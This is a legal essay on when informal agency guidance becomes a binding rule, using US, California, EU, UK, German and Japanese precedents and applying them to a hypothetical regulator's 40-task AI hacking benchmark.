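Judge Posner's opinion in *Hoctor v. United States Department of Agriculture* (1996), from the federal appeals court in Chicago, concerns numerical standards. Patrick Hoctor kept lions, tigers, cougars and other animals on a farm in Indiana. A valid regulation required animal housing to be strong enough to contain the animals. In 1982 Hoctor built a six-foot fence around his compound at the suggestion of a government veterinarian. The following year the Agriculture Department told its inspectors in an internal memo that dangerous animals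 needed a fence at least eight feet high. Inspectors began citing Hoctor in 1990, and the Department eventually penalised him.

The Department defended the eight-foot figure as an interpretation of the regulation. Posner replied that no one could derive eight feet, rather than seven and a half, nine or ten, from a duty of secure containment. The figure was a reasonable choice among several that would have served as well. He thought making such choices was legislating, so the Department should first have listened to the thousands of dealers who might have to rebuild their fences.

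Posner left agencies two ways to defend a number set without rulemaking. In a technical field, an agency may be able to derive the number from established knowledge. He cited a mine-safety agency that had defined black-lung disease using recognised medical scores for reading X-rays. An agency can also use a number as a rule of thumb. Posner wrote that the Department would have been on "stronger ground" if it had presumed that a lower fence was insecure and let dealers prove otherwise. But he saw a much weaker case for treating a number as interpretation where Congress had told an agency to create standards. An agency that sets a binding number under such an instruction is making a legislative rule, because the statute contains no existing duty for it to interpret.

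The final case, *Appalachian Power*, concerned how often companies had to test. A 1992 EPA regulation required "periodic monitoring" in air-pollution permits when the underlying emission standard had none. In 1998 two EPA directors, Schaeffer and Seitz, told state officials in their *Periodic Monitoring Guidance for Title V Operating Permits Programs* to check whether existing monitoring was good enough and to require more if it was not. Power companies and trade groups for the chemical and petroleum industries challenged the guidance. State officials were already using it to demand instruments that measured smoke continuously when the existing standard called for a trained person to look at the plume.

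EPA pointed to a disclaimer in the last paragraph that the document was intended solely as guidance. Randolph dismissed this as "boilerplate" that EPA had added to all its guidance since 1991. He wrote that a document is binding in practice if the agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and states to believe that permits will fail unless they comply with it. He thought the rest of the guidance read like an imperial decree: "It commands, it requires, it orders, it dictates."

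Randolph also found that the method and frequency of a test are matters of substance. The companies said a single test of a factory chimney could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so moving from yearly to monthly tests would impose a burden. A new way of measuring emissions can also make the same limit stricter. The same reasoning applies to AI evaluations, since an agency that changes the number of attempts per task changes who passes, even if the limit is still 40.

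Randolph's decision relied partly on earlier D.C. Circuit cases about changed interpretations, and the Supreme Court rejected their doctrine in *Perez* in 2015. The result probably still stands, because he also found that EPA had added duties that the 1992 regulation did not contain.

### Wording, practice and legal effect

The D.C. Circuit's *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014) is the best precedent for an agency defending its guidance. Surface coal mining makes nearby streams saltier, and salty water conducts electricity better. In 2011, EPA recommended that conductivity in Appalachian streams not exceed 300 to 500 microsiemens per centimetre. States issue the relevant permits, but EPA can object to them. Mining companies argued that they and the states had no real choice, because EPA would block any permit that ignored its recommendation.

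Judge Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, wrote that the most important factor was the document's actual legal effect. EPA acknowledged that states were free to ignore the guidance. The agency could not base an enforcement action on the guidance or use it to defend refusing a permit. The companies might feel pressure because "the writing is on the wall", but no one had ordered them to do anything. The court dismissed the challenge to the guidance, but any company that was refused a permit could still challenge the refusal.

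This is closer to Starr's dissent than to the majority in *Community Nutrition*. But Kavanaugh distinguished *Appalachian Power* rather than rejecting it. He relied first on the wording of the mining guidance, in which EPA had repeatedly said that it was not binding and had included no relevant commands. He then looked at how EPA had used the guidance, and found a sparse record with no sign that the agency was treating it as binding.

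The amount of evidence about practice therefore depends on when the challenger sues. A court reviewing a new document has few decisions to examine, so the document's wording and stated legal effect will usually settle the question. After several years of decisions, a court can follow *McLouth* and give the agency's conduct more weight than the label it put on the document. A developer that sues on the day the 40-task limit appears will have to argue from the words "will" and "ordinarily", while one that waits until the agency has refused a dozen models can bring the refusal letters. A challenger to the unpublished federal framework may have neither the text nor any refusal letters.

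The D.C. Circuit also said in *National Mining* that an agency makes a legislative rule when it sets legally binding requirements for a permit or licence. So a regulator that made 40 tasks a fixed condition of release would not be able to rely on the decision.

The mining companies also lost their challenge to a second document, in which EPA and the Army Corps of Engineers had agreed on a process, normally lasting 60 days, for discussing 108 stalled permit applications. The court classified this as a procedural rule, which section 553 also exempts from notice and comment, because it did not change the criteria for a permit or which agency made the decision. The government could defend a review period for AI models in the same way if it only organised the work of officials. The defence would be much weaker if developers had to keep their models off the market until the review was over.

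A court can still strike down a voluntary scheme if refusing to join has serious enough consequences. In 1999 the D.C. Circuit struck down a directive from OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, which had offered employers at dangerous workplaces a lower chance of inspection if they joined a programme with safety requirements beyond the law's. The Federalist Society's *D.C. Circuit Vacates OSHA Directive* quotes the court as calling the directive "the practical equivalent of a rule", because an employer had to comply or "suffer the consequences". This is probably the most useful precedent for critics of the federal AI framework. They would have to show that officials attach a comparable consequence to refusing, and they have not yet produced a public record of one.

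Under the practical-effect test, officials who treat similar models alike build up a consistent record, which a challenger can present as proof that they had no discretion. An agency's lawyers might then advise it to write down as little as possible. Posner warned that it would be "no favor to the public" to burden agencies so heavily that they stopped announcing their interpretations. The *Community Nutrition* majority tried to limit the problem by calling its holding narrow and saying that written guidelines help both companies and officials. The problem is serious for AI testing because a limit of 40 that everyone can read is better for developers than an unwritten one. But a regulator can avoid most of the difficulty by giving developers a real chance to argue against the limit in each case and recording its answers.

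### California's underground regulations

California restricts informal standards much more than federal law does. Section 11340.5 of its Government Code bars state agencies from issuing, using or enforcing a guideline, criterion, manual or other standard of general application that amounts to a regulation, unless they have adopted it under the state's Administrative Procedure Act. Lawyers call a standard that violates this an "underground regulation". The state's definition of a regulation includes standards that interpret the law an agency administers, so California lacks the general exemption for interpretive rules that exists in federal law.

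The leading case is *Tidewater Marine Western, Inc. v. Bradshaw* (1996), a unanimous California Supreme Court decision written by Justice Chin. Two shipping companies carried workers and supplies to oil platforms in the Santa Barbara Channel and paid their crews a flat daily rate without overtime. The state's labour-standards division at first decided case by case whether California's overtime rules covered maritime workers. It later replaced those decisions with a written policy that applied the rules to crews who lived in California, had signed their contracts there and worked on boats that sailed only between Californian ports or returned to the same port. The division put the policy in a staff manual without consulting employers, workers or the public.

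The court held that the policy was a regulation and void. It reasoned that an agency adopts a regulation when it intends a standard to apply generally and uses it to implement or interpret the law it enforces, or to govern its own procedure. A federal court might well have accepted the manual as an interpretive rule.

A reading that is "the only legally tenable interpretation" of a law is exempt from rulemaking, but this exception is narrow. In *Morning Star v. SBE*, a company challenged a state department's interpretation of a statute that imposed a fee on businesses whose activities involved hazardous materials. The California Supreme Court found the interpretation reasonable but not the only tenable one, and declared it invalid because the department had not adopted it through rulemaking. An agency could hardly claim that a score of 40 out of 100 was the only tenable reading of a word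 like "dangerous".

The same problem could arise with incident reports under SB 53. If staff at the state's Office of Emergency Services wrote a manual listing the test results that developers had to report, a developer could challenge it as an underground regulation, even if they called it informal advice. The office could instead adopt the list as a regulation, or apply the statute to a particular incident without a manual. The Code also exempts some criteria for inspections and investigations if publishing them would help violators escape detection. That exemption might protect a secret set of test questions.

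### The 40-task memo

Suppose Congress passes a law that lets an agency refuse the release of any model that poses an "unreasonable" risk of cyberattacks. The agency then sends its reviewers a memo, without notice and comment, saying that a model solving more than 40 of the 100 tasks "will ordinarily be refused release".

Under *Community Nutrition*, the memo's "will" suggests a binding rule, while "ordinarily" suggests that reviewers may decide otherwise. A court applying *National Mining* to the new memo would ask whether a score of 41 has any legal consequence by itself. If the agency concedes that it must prove an unreasonable risk in every case and cannot cite the memo as proof, the memo is probably a policy statement. If the agency deletes "ordinarily", the memo sets a binding condition for permission to release and is a legislative rule even under the reasoning in *National Mining*.

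Suppose that two years pass and 12 models score above 40. The agency refuses all 12, and in each refusal letter it gives the score as its only reason. Several developers had submitted evidence that their safeguards stopped real attacks, but the reviewers never discussed it. Under *McLouth*, the memo has become a rule, though its text has not changed. The 12 refusals alone would not prove this, because all 12 models might have been dangerous. The reviewers' refusal to consider an argument against the limit is stronger evidence. If they had answered each developer's evidence and approved four of the models, the agency would have a good case that it was exercising discretion.

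The agency might instead defend the memo as an interpretation of "unreasonable risk". Under *Hoctor*, it would have to explain why that phrase implies a cutoff of 40 rather than 35 or 45. This would be easier if trials had shown that models scoring above 40 could usually break into a typical hospital network without human help, and models scoring below 40 could not. It would also help if the memo said that a score above 40 creates a presumption of unreasonable risk, which a developer can rebut by showing that its safeguards work, though the agency would still need to take those rebuttals seriously.

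*Appalachian Power* matters if the agency already has a regulation on testing. Suppose the regulation allows one attempt per task and the memo has reviewers allow ten. A model that solved 37 tasks under the regulation might solve 55 under the memo and fail for exceeding the limit of 40. The agency would in effect have amended its regulation, and it would need notice and comment even if the memo let reviewers make exceptions to the limit.

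The table gives the likely answers for different versions of the memo, assuming no earlier regulation is in place. The California column also assumes that a state agency wrote the memo under a similar state law.

| Wording for a model above 40 | Practice | Federal law | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| "will be refused" | No decisions yet | Legislative rule | Regulation |
| "will ordinarily be refused" | No decisions yet | Probably a policy statement | Regulation |
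| "will ordinarily be refused" | 12 of 12 refused on the score alone | Probably a legislative rule | Regulation |
| "will ordinarily be refused" | 8 of 12 refused, with answers to the developers' evidence | Policy statement | Regulation |
| "may be refused" | 12 of 12 refused on the score alone | Probably a legislative rule | Regulation |
| "may be refused" | 8 of 12 refused, with answers to the developers' evidence | Policy statement | Probably a regulation |

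Under federal law, the answer depends on how the agency behaves, so it is hard for a developer to predict. Kavanaugh called the federal inquiry "quite difficult and confused". Under California law, the answer is nearly the same in every row, but a state agency must go through rulemaking even for sensible and flexible guidance.

### What a successful challenger obtains

A court that finds an informal standard invalid can vacate it (cancel it), remand the matter (send it back to the agency), or do both, as courts often do. Sometimes a court remands without vacating, usually because cancelling the standard at once would be too disruptive. The standard then stays in force while the agency repairs it.

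The companies in *Appalachian Power* won the broadest relief in the four cases. They had challenged only parts of the guidance, but the court set all of it aside because the parts were closely connected. State officials could no longer rely on it to demand more frequent monitoring where the emission standard already required periodic tests. EPA's copy of the Schaeffer and Seitz guidance now carries a notice that it is there for historical purposes and no one should rely on it. If a court set aside the whole 40-task memo, every developer would benefit, including those that had not sued.

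The court vacated the order against Hoctor, but it did not decide that six feet was high enough, and it left open whether the Department could have penalised him for a fence that was in fact unsafe. A developer could similarly win its case over the limit of 40 and then face a second refusal, this time on direct evidence that its model could attack a hospital.

The shipping companies in *Tidewater* gained even less. The court declared the manual void as an informal interpretation of the overtime rules, but held that the state could still enforce the rules themselves. It also agreed that the companies should lose the injunction they had won at trial. Similarly, a developer that gets a state office's manual declared void would still have to obey SB 53.

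Under these rulings, an agency can still adopt a limit of 40 through notice and comment, or it may be able to keep the number as nonbinding guidance. The *Community Nutrition* court told the FDA that it could continue to use action levels if it stopped treating them as binding, and the FDA's *Action Levels for Poisonous or Deleterious Substances* (2000) still listed aflatoxin 13 years after the ruling. The plaintiffs also failed to make the FDA act against producers who blended contaminated corn with clean corn, because the court left enforcement to the agency's discretion. A group that thinks 40 is too lax could therefore get the limit cancelled and still be unable to make the agency block a model.

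The Administrative Procedure Act does not provide money damages, so a developer could not use it to recover sales lost while waiting for a ruling. McLouth filed its petition in September 1981 and won in February 1988, and the court then sent the matter back to EPA without taking the sludge off the list. A developer whose model will be obsolete within a year would gain little from such a victory, although the memo would no longer apply to its next model.

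## The view that a regulator is bound by the standards it has published

The companies in *McLouth* and *Appalachian Power* asked courts to free them from informal standards. A developer may instead want to hold a regulator to one. Suppose developers need a regulator's approval before they release a model. The regulator publishes the 100-task hacking test as guidance and announces that it will approve any model that solves 40 tasks or fewer. A developer spends eight months building its safeguards and internal tests around that test, and its model solves 37 tasks. The regulator then runs an unpublished test, which gives the model a week to break into a simulated hospital network, and refuses approval because the model gets in. On this view, the developer can hold the regulator to the published test, even though the regulator never made it a formal rule.

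One argument for binding the regulator is fairness, since the developer had no other way to learn what the regulator would accept and spent money relying on the published standards. The argument from arbitrary power is probably stronger. A regulator that can choose its test after seeing a model's score can approve a company it likes and refuse one it dislikes, and outsiders could not tell from the results that it had done so. Publishing the criteria prevents this only if the regulator has to apply them.

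The developer can base such a claim on three grounds: an agency must follow its own rules, explain a change of course, and treat like cases alike. If the developer shows that the regulator broke a binding rule, it may be entitled to a decision under the old test. If it shows only that the regulator failed to explain the change, the regulator may refuse again and give better reasons. The equal treatment argument helps if the regulator approved a comparable model, such as a rival's that also solved 37 tasks and was never tested on the hospital network.

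### An agency's own rules

The duty of US agencies to follow their own rules is called the *Accardi* doctrine, after the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Accardi admitted that the government could deport him but asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to suspend his deportation. Regulations required the Board to use its own discretion. Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had prejudged the case by issuing a confidential list of "unsavory characters" that included him. The Court held that this would have violated the regulations, and it sent the case back for a hearing on whether it had happened. The doctrine entitled Accardi to that hearing, but not to stay in the country. The trial judge found that the Board's members had decided freely, and the Supreme Court upheld that finding in 1955.

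The rule applies even to officials with full discretion. Congress had given the Secretary of State absolute discretion to dismiss employees, but his department's regulations required him to consider the complete file first. In 1951 he dismissed a Foreign Service officer without trying to do so. In *Service v. Dulles* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the regulations bound him and the dismissal was invalid.

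The Court limited the doctrine in *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball* (1970). The Interstate Commerce Commission, which licensed trucking companies, required applicants for temporary authority over a route to supply certain information. It granted authority to American Farm Lines although some of the information was missing, and rival carriers sued. The Court held that an agency may relax procedural rules it adopted for the orderly conduct of its own business, unless the complaining party can show substantial prejudice. The Commission's rules were meant to help it decide on applications, not to protect competitors.

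A developer therefore could not overturn a refusal merely because the regulator accepted a late report from its testers. The developer would have a better argument if a rule specified one attempt per task and the regulator allowed ten, since the extra attempts could put the model over the limit.

The bigger obstacle is that *Accardi* and *Service* concerned formal regulations. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told a woman that she did not qualify for benefits and did not advise her to apply in writing, although the agency's internal claims manual required that advice. The Supreme Court held that the manual had no legal force and did not bind the agency. Lower courts have sometimes applied *Accardi* to less formal documents, but they usually ask whether the agency meant to bind itself.

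A developer that proves the regulator meant the limit of 40 to be binding also gives critics of the limit good evidence that the guidance needed notice and comment, as the FDA's aflatoxin level did in *Community Nutrition*. The developer could persuade a court that the published test was binding and then lose the test because it was issued without notice and comment.

### A change of course

An agency's duty to explain a change of position applies even if the old position was not binding, so it suits guidance better. The main authority is *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission, which polices indecency on broadcast television, had distinguished literal uses of offensive words from fleeting uses as expletives, and had not acted against the fleeting uses. In a later case it dropped the distinction and decided that a single expletive could be indecent.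 The Supreme Court accepted the change. It held that an agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. The agency must explain itself more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy.

Under this test, the regulator could say that the 100 tasks each take a few hours, that recent models can plan attacks lasting several days, and that it now tests for those too. A court would probably accept that explanation. It would be less likely to accept a refusal letter that reported the hospital test result without mentioning the 40-task limit.

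Fox returned to the Supreme Court in 2012 and won on due process grounds, which protected the networks more than the duty to explain had. The Court set aside the Commission's findings against Fox and ABC because neither network had fair notice, at the time of broadcast, that a fleeting expletive or a moment of nudity could break the rules. But the Commission was judging past broadcasts, whereas a regulator that refuses to approve an unreleased model is not punishing anyone. The analogy would be closer if the regulator approved the model at 37 tasks and later fined the developer for releasing it.

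US courts usually treat inconsistency between applicants as arbitrary too. In *Independent Petroleum Association v. Babbitt* (1996), the D.C. Circuit said that an agency must treat similar cases similarly unless it can give a legitimate reason for the difference. The regulator might meet that requirement by showing that it approved the rival's model before the hospital test existed.

### The e-cigarette applications

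The closest US precedent for an AI developer is the Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). A 2009 statute requires the FDA to refuse permission to sell a new tobacco product unless the applicant shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA weighs the chance that the product will help smokers quit against the chance that it will attract people who don't smoke. The FDA applied this requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016, and a court later set a deadline of 9 September 2020 for applications. An AI statute that required approval before release might use similarly broad language.

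The FDA told companies what to submit through public meetings, guidance and a proposed rule:

- On scientific evidence, it said in 2018 that it would require no specific studies. In its 2019 guidance it did not ask for long-term studies and said that literature reviews and other evidence might be enough, though it called such reviews "a less robust form of support".
- It recommended that applicants compare their product with others and let them choose which, if they justified the choice.
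- In 2020 it said it would give priority to enforcement against flavoured products sold in cartridges, which were popular with teenagers.
- It called marketing plans, meaning a company's measures to keep its product away from minors, "critical" to its review.

Triton and Vapetasia, two makers of flavoured liquids, applied on the last day. Their products, with names such as "Killer Kustard Blueberry", were for refillable devices, not cartridges. Both companies submitted marketing plans and a scientific literature review, and Vapetasia added a survey in which about 83 per cent of respondents said that e-cigarettes had helped them quit smoking. In total, more than 500 companies submitted applications for over 6.5 million products.

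In July 2021 an internal FDA memo told reviewers to treat an application as having a "fatal flaw" if it contained neither a randomised controlled trial nor a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. A second memo in August allowed other robust evidence, but the FDA withdrew it eight days later. The agency then refused both companies' applications because they had not shown, by a trial, a cohort study or other reliable evidence, that their flavours benefited adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products did. The FDA did not evaluate the companies' marketing plans, "for the sake of efficiency". It adopted its final rule on applications in October 2021, after these refusals.

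*Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024) is perhaps the strongest judicial statement of the view that published standards bind regulators. The full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against the FDA by 10 votes to 6, The Volokh Conspiracy reported. Judge Oldham wrote that the agency had sent manufacturers "on a wild goose chase". He found that it had given no fair notice of its real requirements, had not admitted or explained its change of position, and had ignored companies that spent "untold millions" following its instructions. He also rejected the defence that the guidance was too heavily qualified to promise anything. Five other appeals courts had sided with the FDA, according to National Law Review, while the Eleventh Circuit had ruled against it because the agency had not read the companies' marketing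 plans.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously vacated the decision. Justice Alito agreed that an agency "should not mislead regulated entities", but he treated the companies' complaints as a claim that the FDA had changed its position, and he found no change on the first three subjects. The FDA had never said what minimum evidence it would accept, so it broke no commitment by finding the companies' evidence too weak. The literature review had found too little evidence to tell whether flavours helped smokers quit, and Vapetasia had not tied its survey to its own flavours. The FDA had not told applicants to compare their flavours with tobacco, but Alito called that requirement a "natural consequence" of its advice on comparisons and its stated worries about flavours and young people. The FDA had also never promised to spare other products when it gave priority to cartridges.

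Alito added that even if the FDA had changed its position on devices, it had good reasons, because teenagers had moved from flavoured cartridges to flavoured disposables. He gave little weight to the companies' reliance because they had guessed how the FDA would use its enforcement discretion, whereas an earlier case had involved "decades of industry reliance". Few AI developers could show reliance that long. But reliance need not last decades to count, because in 2020 the Court faulted the government for ignoring reliance on DACA, a five-year-old immigration policy.

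The companies also argued that reviewers had secretly applied the "fatal flaw" memo. The Court accepted the FDA's statement that its internal memos had played no part in the decisions, and said that it would question such a statement only on a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". A developer that suspected a regulator of using an unpublished test would have to make the same showing, usually without an internal memo as evidence.

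Marketing plans were different, because the FDA had made a definite statement about them and then ignored it. The agency no longer disputed that this was an error, but argued that it was harmless because it had later read other companies' similar plans and still refused them. The Court thought that the Fifth Circuit had been too strict in rejecting this argument and that the FDA's own test might be too lenient, so it returned the question to the Fifth Circuit. *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) observes that the Court gave "little additional" guidance. If the FDA is right, a regulator that refused an AI model without reading the developer's safeguards evidence could defend its refusal by pointing to other models that failed with similar safeguards.

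The Court did not decide whether an agency must justify departing from nonbinding guidance. Both sides assumed that it must, and the Court decided the case on that assumption. The Court also did not decide whether the FDA should have used notice and comment, or whether refusing the companies without clear notice violated due process.

The developer's case in the 37-task example is stronger than Triton's. "We will approve any model that solves 40 tasks or fewer" is a commitment, and a refusal at 37 contradicts it. If the regulator had written that a score of 40 or fewer "will generally support approval, together with other evidence the agency finds sufficient", the hospital test would look like a request for other evidence, and *Wages* would favour the regulator. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected to the majority's description of an agency "feeling its way toward a final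 stance", because she thought the FDA had reasonably left applicants some flexibility. The two descriptions make little difference to an applicant, which could not tell in advance what would be enough under either.

### The sequel in 2026

The notice-and-comment question arose again in the Fifth Circuit's *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration*, decided on 19 August 2026. NicQuid and other companies challenged similar refusals. The court held that *Wages* ruled out their argument that requiring a comparison with tobacco flavours was arbitrary. But it found that the requirement was a substantive rule, which the FDA should have adopted through notice and comment, and it cancelled the refusals.

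Judge Smith relied on two internal memos from October 2022 and on the refusal of more than a million flavoured products. In his view, the memos had settled the policy for menthol products before reviewers applied it. He did not believe that so many applications could have had materially the same facts. He also held that an agency cannot create a rigid general rule through informal licensing decisions, in which applicants get no hearing and no chance to correct their applications.

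This argument may be more useful to developers in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi than any claim that the regulator broke its promises. A developer that cannot prove a change of position might still show that the hospital test is an unpublished rule the regulator now applies to everyone. The ruling is open to dispute because the FDA said it had assessed NicQuid's evidence individually, and agencies have long had wide freedom to develop standards case by case. The court also told the FDA that it could adopt the same requirement again through rulemaking, so NicQuid may only have delayed the requirement.

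### Systems that bind regulators more firmly

EU courts treat a published policy as a limit that an institution sets on its own discretion. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), members of a heating-pipe cartel challenged fines that the European Commission had calculated under guidelines issued after the cartel ended. The Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from such guidelines in a particular case without reasons compatible with equal treatment, even though the guidelines are not rules of law. Departing without such reasons may also breach the principle of legitimate expectations, which protects people who rely on clear assurances from an authority. The companies still lost, because the Court thought that a careful business should have foreseen that the Commission might change how it set fines.

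In *Kotnik* (2016), which arose from Slovenia's bank rescues, the Court applied the same reasoning to a Commission notice on state aid. The notice bound the Commission but not the member states, and the Commission still had to consider exceptional circumstances that a state raised. Investors who lost money had no legitimate expectation of better treatment, because no one had given them a precise assurance. The guidelines on general-purpose AI probably limit the Commission in the same way, since it has said it will base its enforcement on them.

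UK courts have gone further in protecting individuals. In *Lumba* (2011), the Home Office's published policy presumed that foreign prisoners who had served their sentences should be released while they waited for deportation, but from 2006 to 2008 officials secretly followed a near-blanket policy of detaining them. The Supreme Court held that a secret policy could not lawfully contradict the published one, and that the detentions were unlawful. It awarded only nominal damages, because officials would have detained the men under the published policy too. The case contrasts sharply with *Wages*, though the American judges did not have such clear proof of a secret policy.

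In *Mandalia* (2015), an Indian student applied to extend his visa with bank statements that did not cover the full 28 days the rules required. The Home Office had instructed caseworkers to ask for missing statements in such cases, but it refused him without asking. The Supreme Court held that he was entitled to have the instruction followed unless there was a good reason to depart from it, even though he had probably never heard of it. A developer in the UK would therefore not need to prove eight months of reliance on the 40-task limit.

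German law gives the greatest force to some technical standards. An ordinary administrative guideline binds an agency indirectly, because the constitution's equality clause obliges the agency to treat new applicants as it has treated earlier ones. In the *Wyhl* judgment of 1985, about a planned nuclear plant on the upper Rhine, the Federal Administrative Court recognised a stronger kind of guideline. It called the Interior Ministry's method for calculating the public's exposure to radiation "norm-concretising", meaning that the method gave specific content to a safety duty that the legislature had deliberately left open. Such a standard binds agencies and, within limits, the courts. Later judgments have made clear that it loses this force when new scientific knowledge makes it outdated. German courts have accepted the category mainly in environmental and technical-safety law, so an AI test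 would qualify only if a statute left a comparable gap for the executive to fill.

Under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, an agency that decides on applications must set review standards, make them as specific as the nature of the permission allows, and normally publish them. National agencies must usually also take public comments on the standards, which gives companies some of the protection of US rulemaking. In a 2015 case about a pachinko parlour, Japan's Supreme Court considered similar published standards for penalties. It said that an agency abuses its discretion if it departs from them without special circumstances, citing equal treatment and the trust of the people affected.

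The court's 1992 *Ikata* judgment limits that trust. Residents had challenged the licence of a reactor on the island of Shikoku. The court said that judges should ask whether the review standards were unreasonable by current scientific knowledge, and whether the experts had made serious mistakes in applying them. The residents lost, but under this test a court can overturn a licence even if the applicant met every published standard.

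### The 37-task model in each system

The table shows how these doctrines apply to the refused model if the regulator published the limit as guidance, has a broad statutory power to refuse dangerous models, and lawfully runs the hospital test.

| System | Refusal with no explanation of the new test | Refusal with evidence of a danger the old test missed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably invalid, if the duty to explain covers guidance | Probably valid, if the regulator admits the change and considers reliance |
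| European Union | Invalid for breach of equal treatment or legitimate expectations | Probably valid, if the regulator treats comparable models the same way |
| United Kingdom | Invalid | Probably valid, because the danger is a good reason to depart from the policy |
| Germany | Invalid, if the test is norm-concretising or the regulator has applied it consistently | Valid, if new knowledge has overtaken the old test |
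| Japan | Invalid | Probably valid, if the danger counts as a special circumstance |

The systems differ more in how they treat an unexplained refusal than a justified one. In the United States, the developer must first persuade a court that the duty to explain applies to guidance, and then that the regulator's wording was a commitment. In the other four systems, the published standard is the normal basis for the decision, and the regulator must justify departing from it.

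In most of these cases, a developer that won would get a new decision, not an approval. German courts can order an agency to grant a permit when the law leaves it no choice, but a statute that requires a regulator to judge "unreasonable risk" would usually leave it some.

### New dangers

The main objection is that a published test covers only the dangers known when it was written. A regulator might write the 100 tasks in January and learn in June that models can run attacks for a week without help. If it still has to approve a model because it solved only 37 of the tasks, people could be harmed for the sake of protecting a company's expectations. Publication also makes the problem worse, because a developer can train its model to do badly on the known tasks without losing the underlying skill.

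Defenders reply that these systems restrict unexplained and selective changes, but that none requires a regulator to approve a model it can show to be dangerous. Japan's experience with reactors suggests that a country with binding review standards can still act on new knowledge. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, it amended its reactor law to let the regulator apply new safety standards to reactors that already had licences. A regulator can also deal with training to the test by publishing the skills it measures, the conditions and the limit, while keeping the tasks secret.

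This answers the objection where the regulator has evidence, but it is less convincing where the regulator has only a strong suspicion and the developer plans to release the model next week. A reasoned decision takes time, and the regulator may not be able to show what the old test missed until it has run a new one. The published guidance could allow a short delay for further tests when officials describe in writing a specific danger. A developer could still rely on the limit of 40, and the regulator would be following its own guidance when it ran the hospital test.

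The harder problem is that regulators can promise less to avoid being bound. In *Wages* the FDA won largely because its guidance was noncommittal, and a US agency's lawyers could reasonably conclude that saying "other evidence may be required" is safer than setting a limit of 40. The companies did not argue that the statute obliged the FDA to issue detailed guidance. A Japanese agency has less room to be vague, because the law requires it to make its standards as specific as the subject allows.

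## The view that technical standards gain legal force from the laws that refer to them

Regulators of electrical wiring, fire alarms and children's toys often rely on tests written by engineers outside government, and on this view the same method would suit frontier models. A document from a standards body, such as the 100-task hacking test, has no legal force until a valid law refers to it. The wording of that law determines how much force the test has. The law can require the test, presume that a developer whose model passes it has complied, or only let a court consider it as evidence.

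Supporters see technical standards as a distinct kind of norm because a test method depends mostly on expertise, whereas a statute expresses a political choice, such as how much risk of cyberattack the public should bear. Few legislators or judges know how many attempts per task a test needs to give a reliable result. The people who do know mostly work for developers, universities and testing firms, and a standards body gives them a procedure for reaching agreement. When an agency adopts their test through a valid rule, it also avoids the dispute over informal guidance, because developers can see which rule binds them and which agency is responsible for it.

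### Incorporation by reference in the United States

Section 12(d) of the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use standards from "voluntary consensus standards bodies" unless that would be unlawful or impractical. Circular A-119, from the White House budget office (OMB, 2016), explains how agencies should apply the Act. An agency that writes its own standard when a consensus standard exists must report its reasons.

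A private test qualifies as a consensus standard only if the body that wrote it is open to interested parties, gives them due process and a way to appeal, and works by consensus, which requires general agreement but not unanimity. No single interest may dominate the body. A test that five frontier developers wrote among themselves would probably fail that last requirement. An agency could still use it if no suitable consensus standard existed, because the Circular allows other private standards in that case.

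Under the Circular, agencies also keep the power to decide how much risk is acceptable. OMB expects them to give less scrutiny to standards that are mainly empirical, such as methods of measurement, than to standards containing judgments that are less objective. So an agency could adopt the 100 tasks from a standards body with fairly little scrutiny, but it ought to examine the limit of 40 much more closely, or set the limit itself.

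To make the test binding, the agency incorporates it by reference, under a procedure in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2015). If the agency already has statutory power over frontier models, it would proceed as follows:

1. It proposes a rule that requires the test. In the preamble it summarises the test and explains how interested people can get a copy.
2. It takes public comments on the rule, including comments on the test.
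3. At least 20 working days before submitting the final rule for publication, it asks the Director of the Federal Register for approval. It also files a copy of the test with the Director's office.
4. It publishes the final rule, which states that the test is a requirement and identifies it exactly. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, requires the title, date, edition, author, publisher and identification number.

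The Federal Register then contains only the reference, but a federal statute treats the whole test as published there if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects. The test now binds developers in the same way as the rest of the rule.

Incorporation covers only the edition that the Director approved. Later revisions have no legal effect until the agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register and amends the regulation. This is because the approved edition is the one the public commented on and the Director has on file. If each new edition became law automatically, a private body could change developers' duties without consulting anyone outside its own committee.

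This restriction is awkward for AI benchmarks. Suppose a standards body revises its hacking test every three months. An agency proposes a rule based on edition 3 in January 2027 and finishes it in January 2028, when the body publishes edition 7. Developers must still run edition 3, whose tasks may by then be too easy or have appeared in training data. OMB asks agencies to review incorporated standards every three to five years, or every 12 to 20 editions of this test. It recommends an earlier review where technology has changed or health and safety urgently require one.

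An agency can reduce the delay in several ways. For an uncontroversial update, the Circular suggests a direct final rule, which takes effect without a separate proposal unless someone objects. Replacing ten leaked tasks might qualify, but raising the number of attempts from one to ten would not, because more models would fail. The agency could also keep edition 3 in the rule and accept newer editions as an alternative way to comply. Or it could write a performance standard, which states the required result rather than the method and which OMB prefers where feasible. A duty to show that a model "cannot break into a typical hospital network without human help" would not go out of date when the tasks did, but the developer and the agency would have to argue about what counts as showing it.

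Secrecy is a harder problem. Evaluators often keep benchmark tasks private so that developers can't train on them, but a test that no one outside the standards body may read is hardly "reasonably available". An agency could incorporate only the published method, but whoever chose the tasks would then control the test's difficulty without going through the consensus process or public comment.

Agencies also can't easily use this procedure for their own documents. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Director presumes that an agency's own publication is unsuitable for incorporation, with narrow exceptions. An agency that wants its own benchmark to bind developers should normally print it in the rule.

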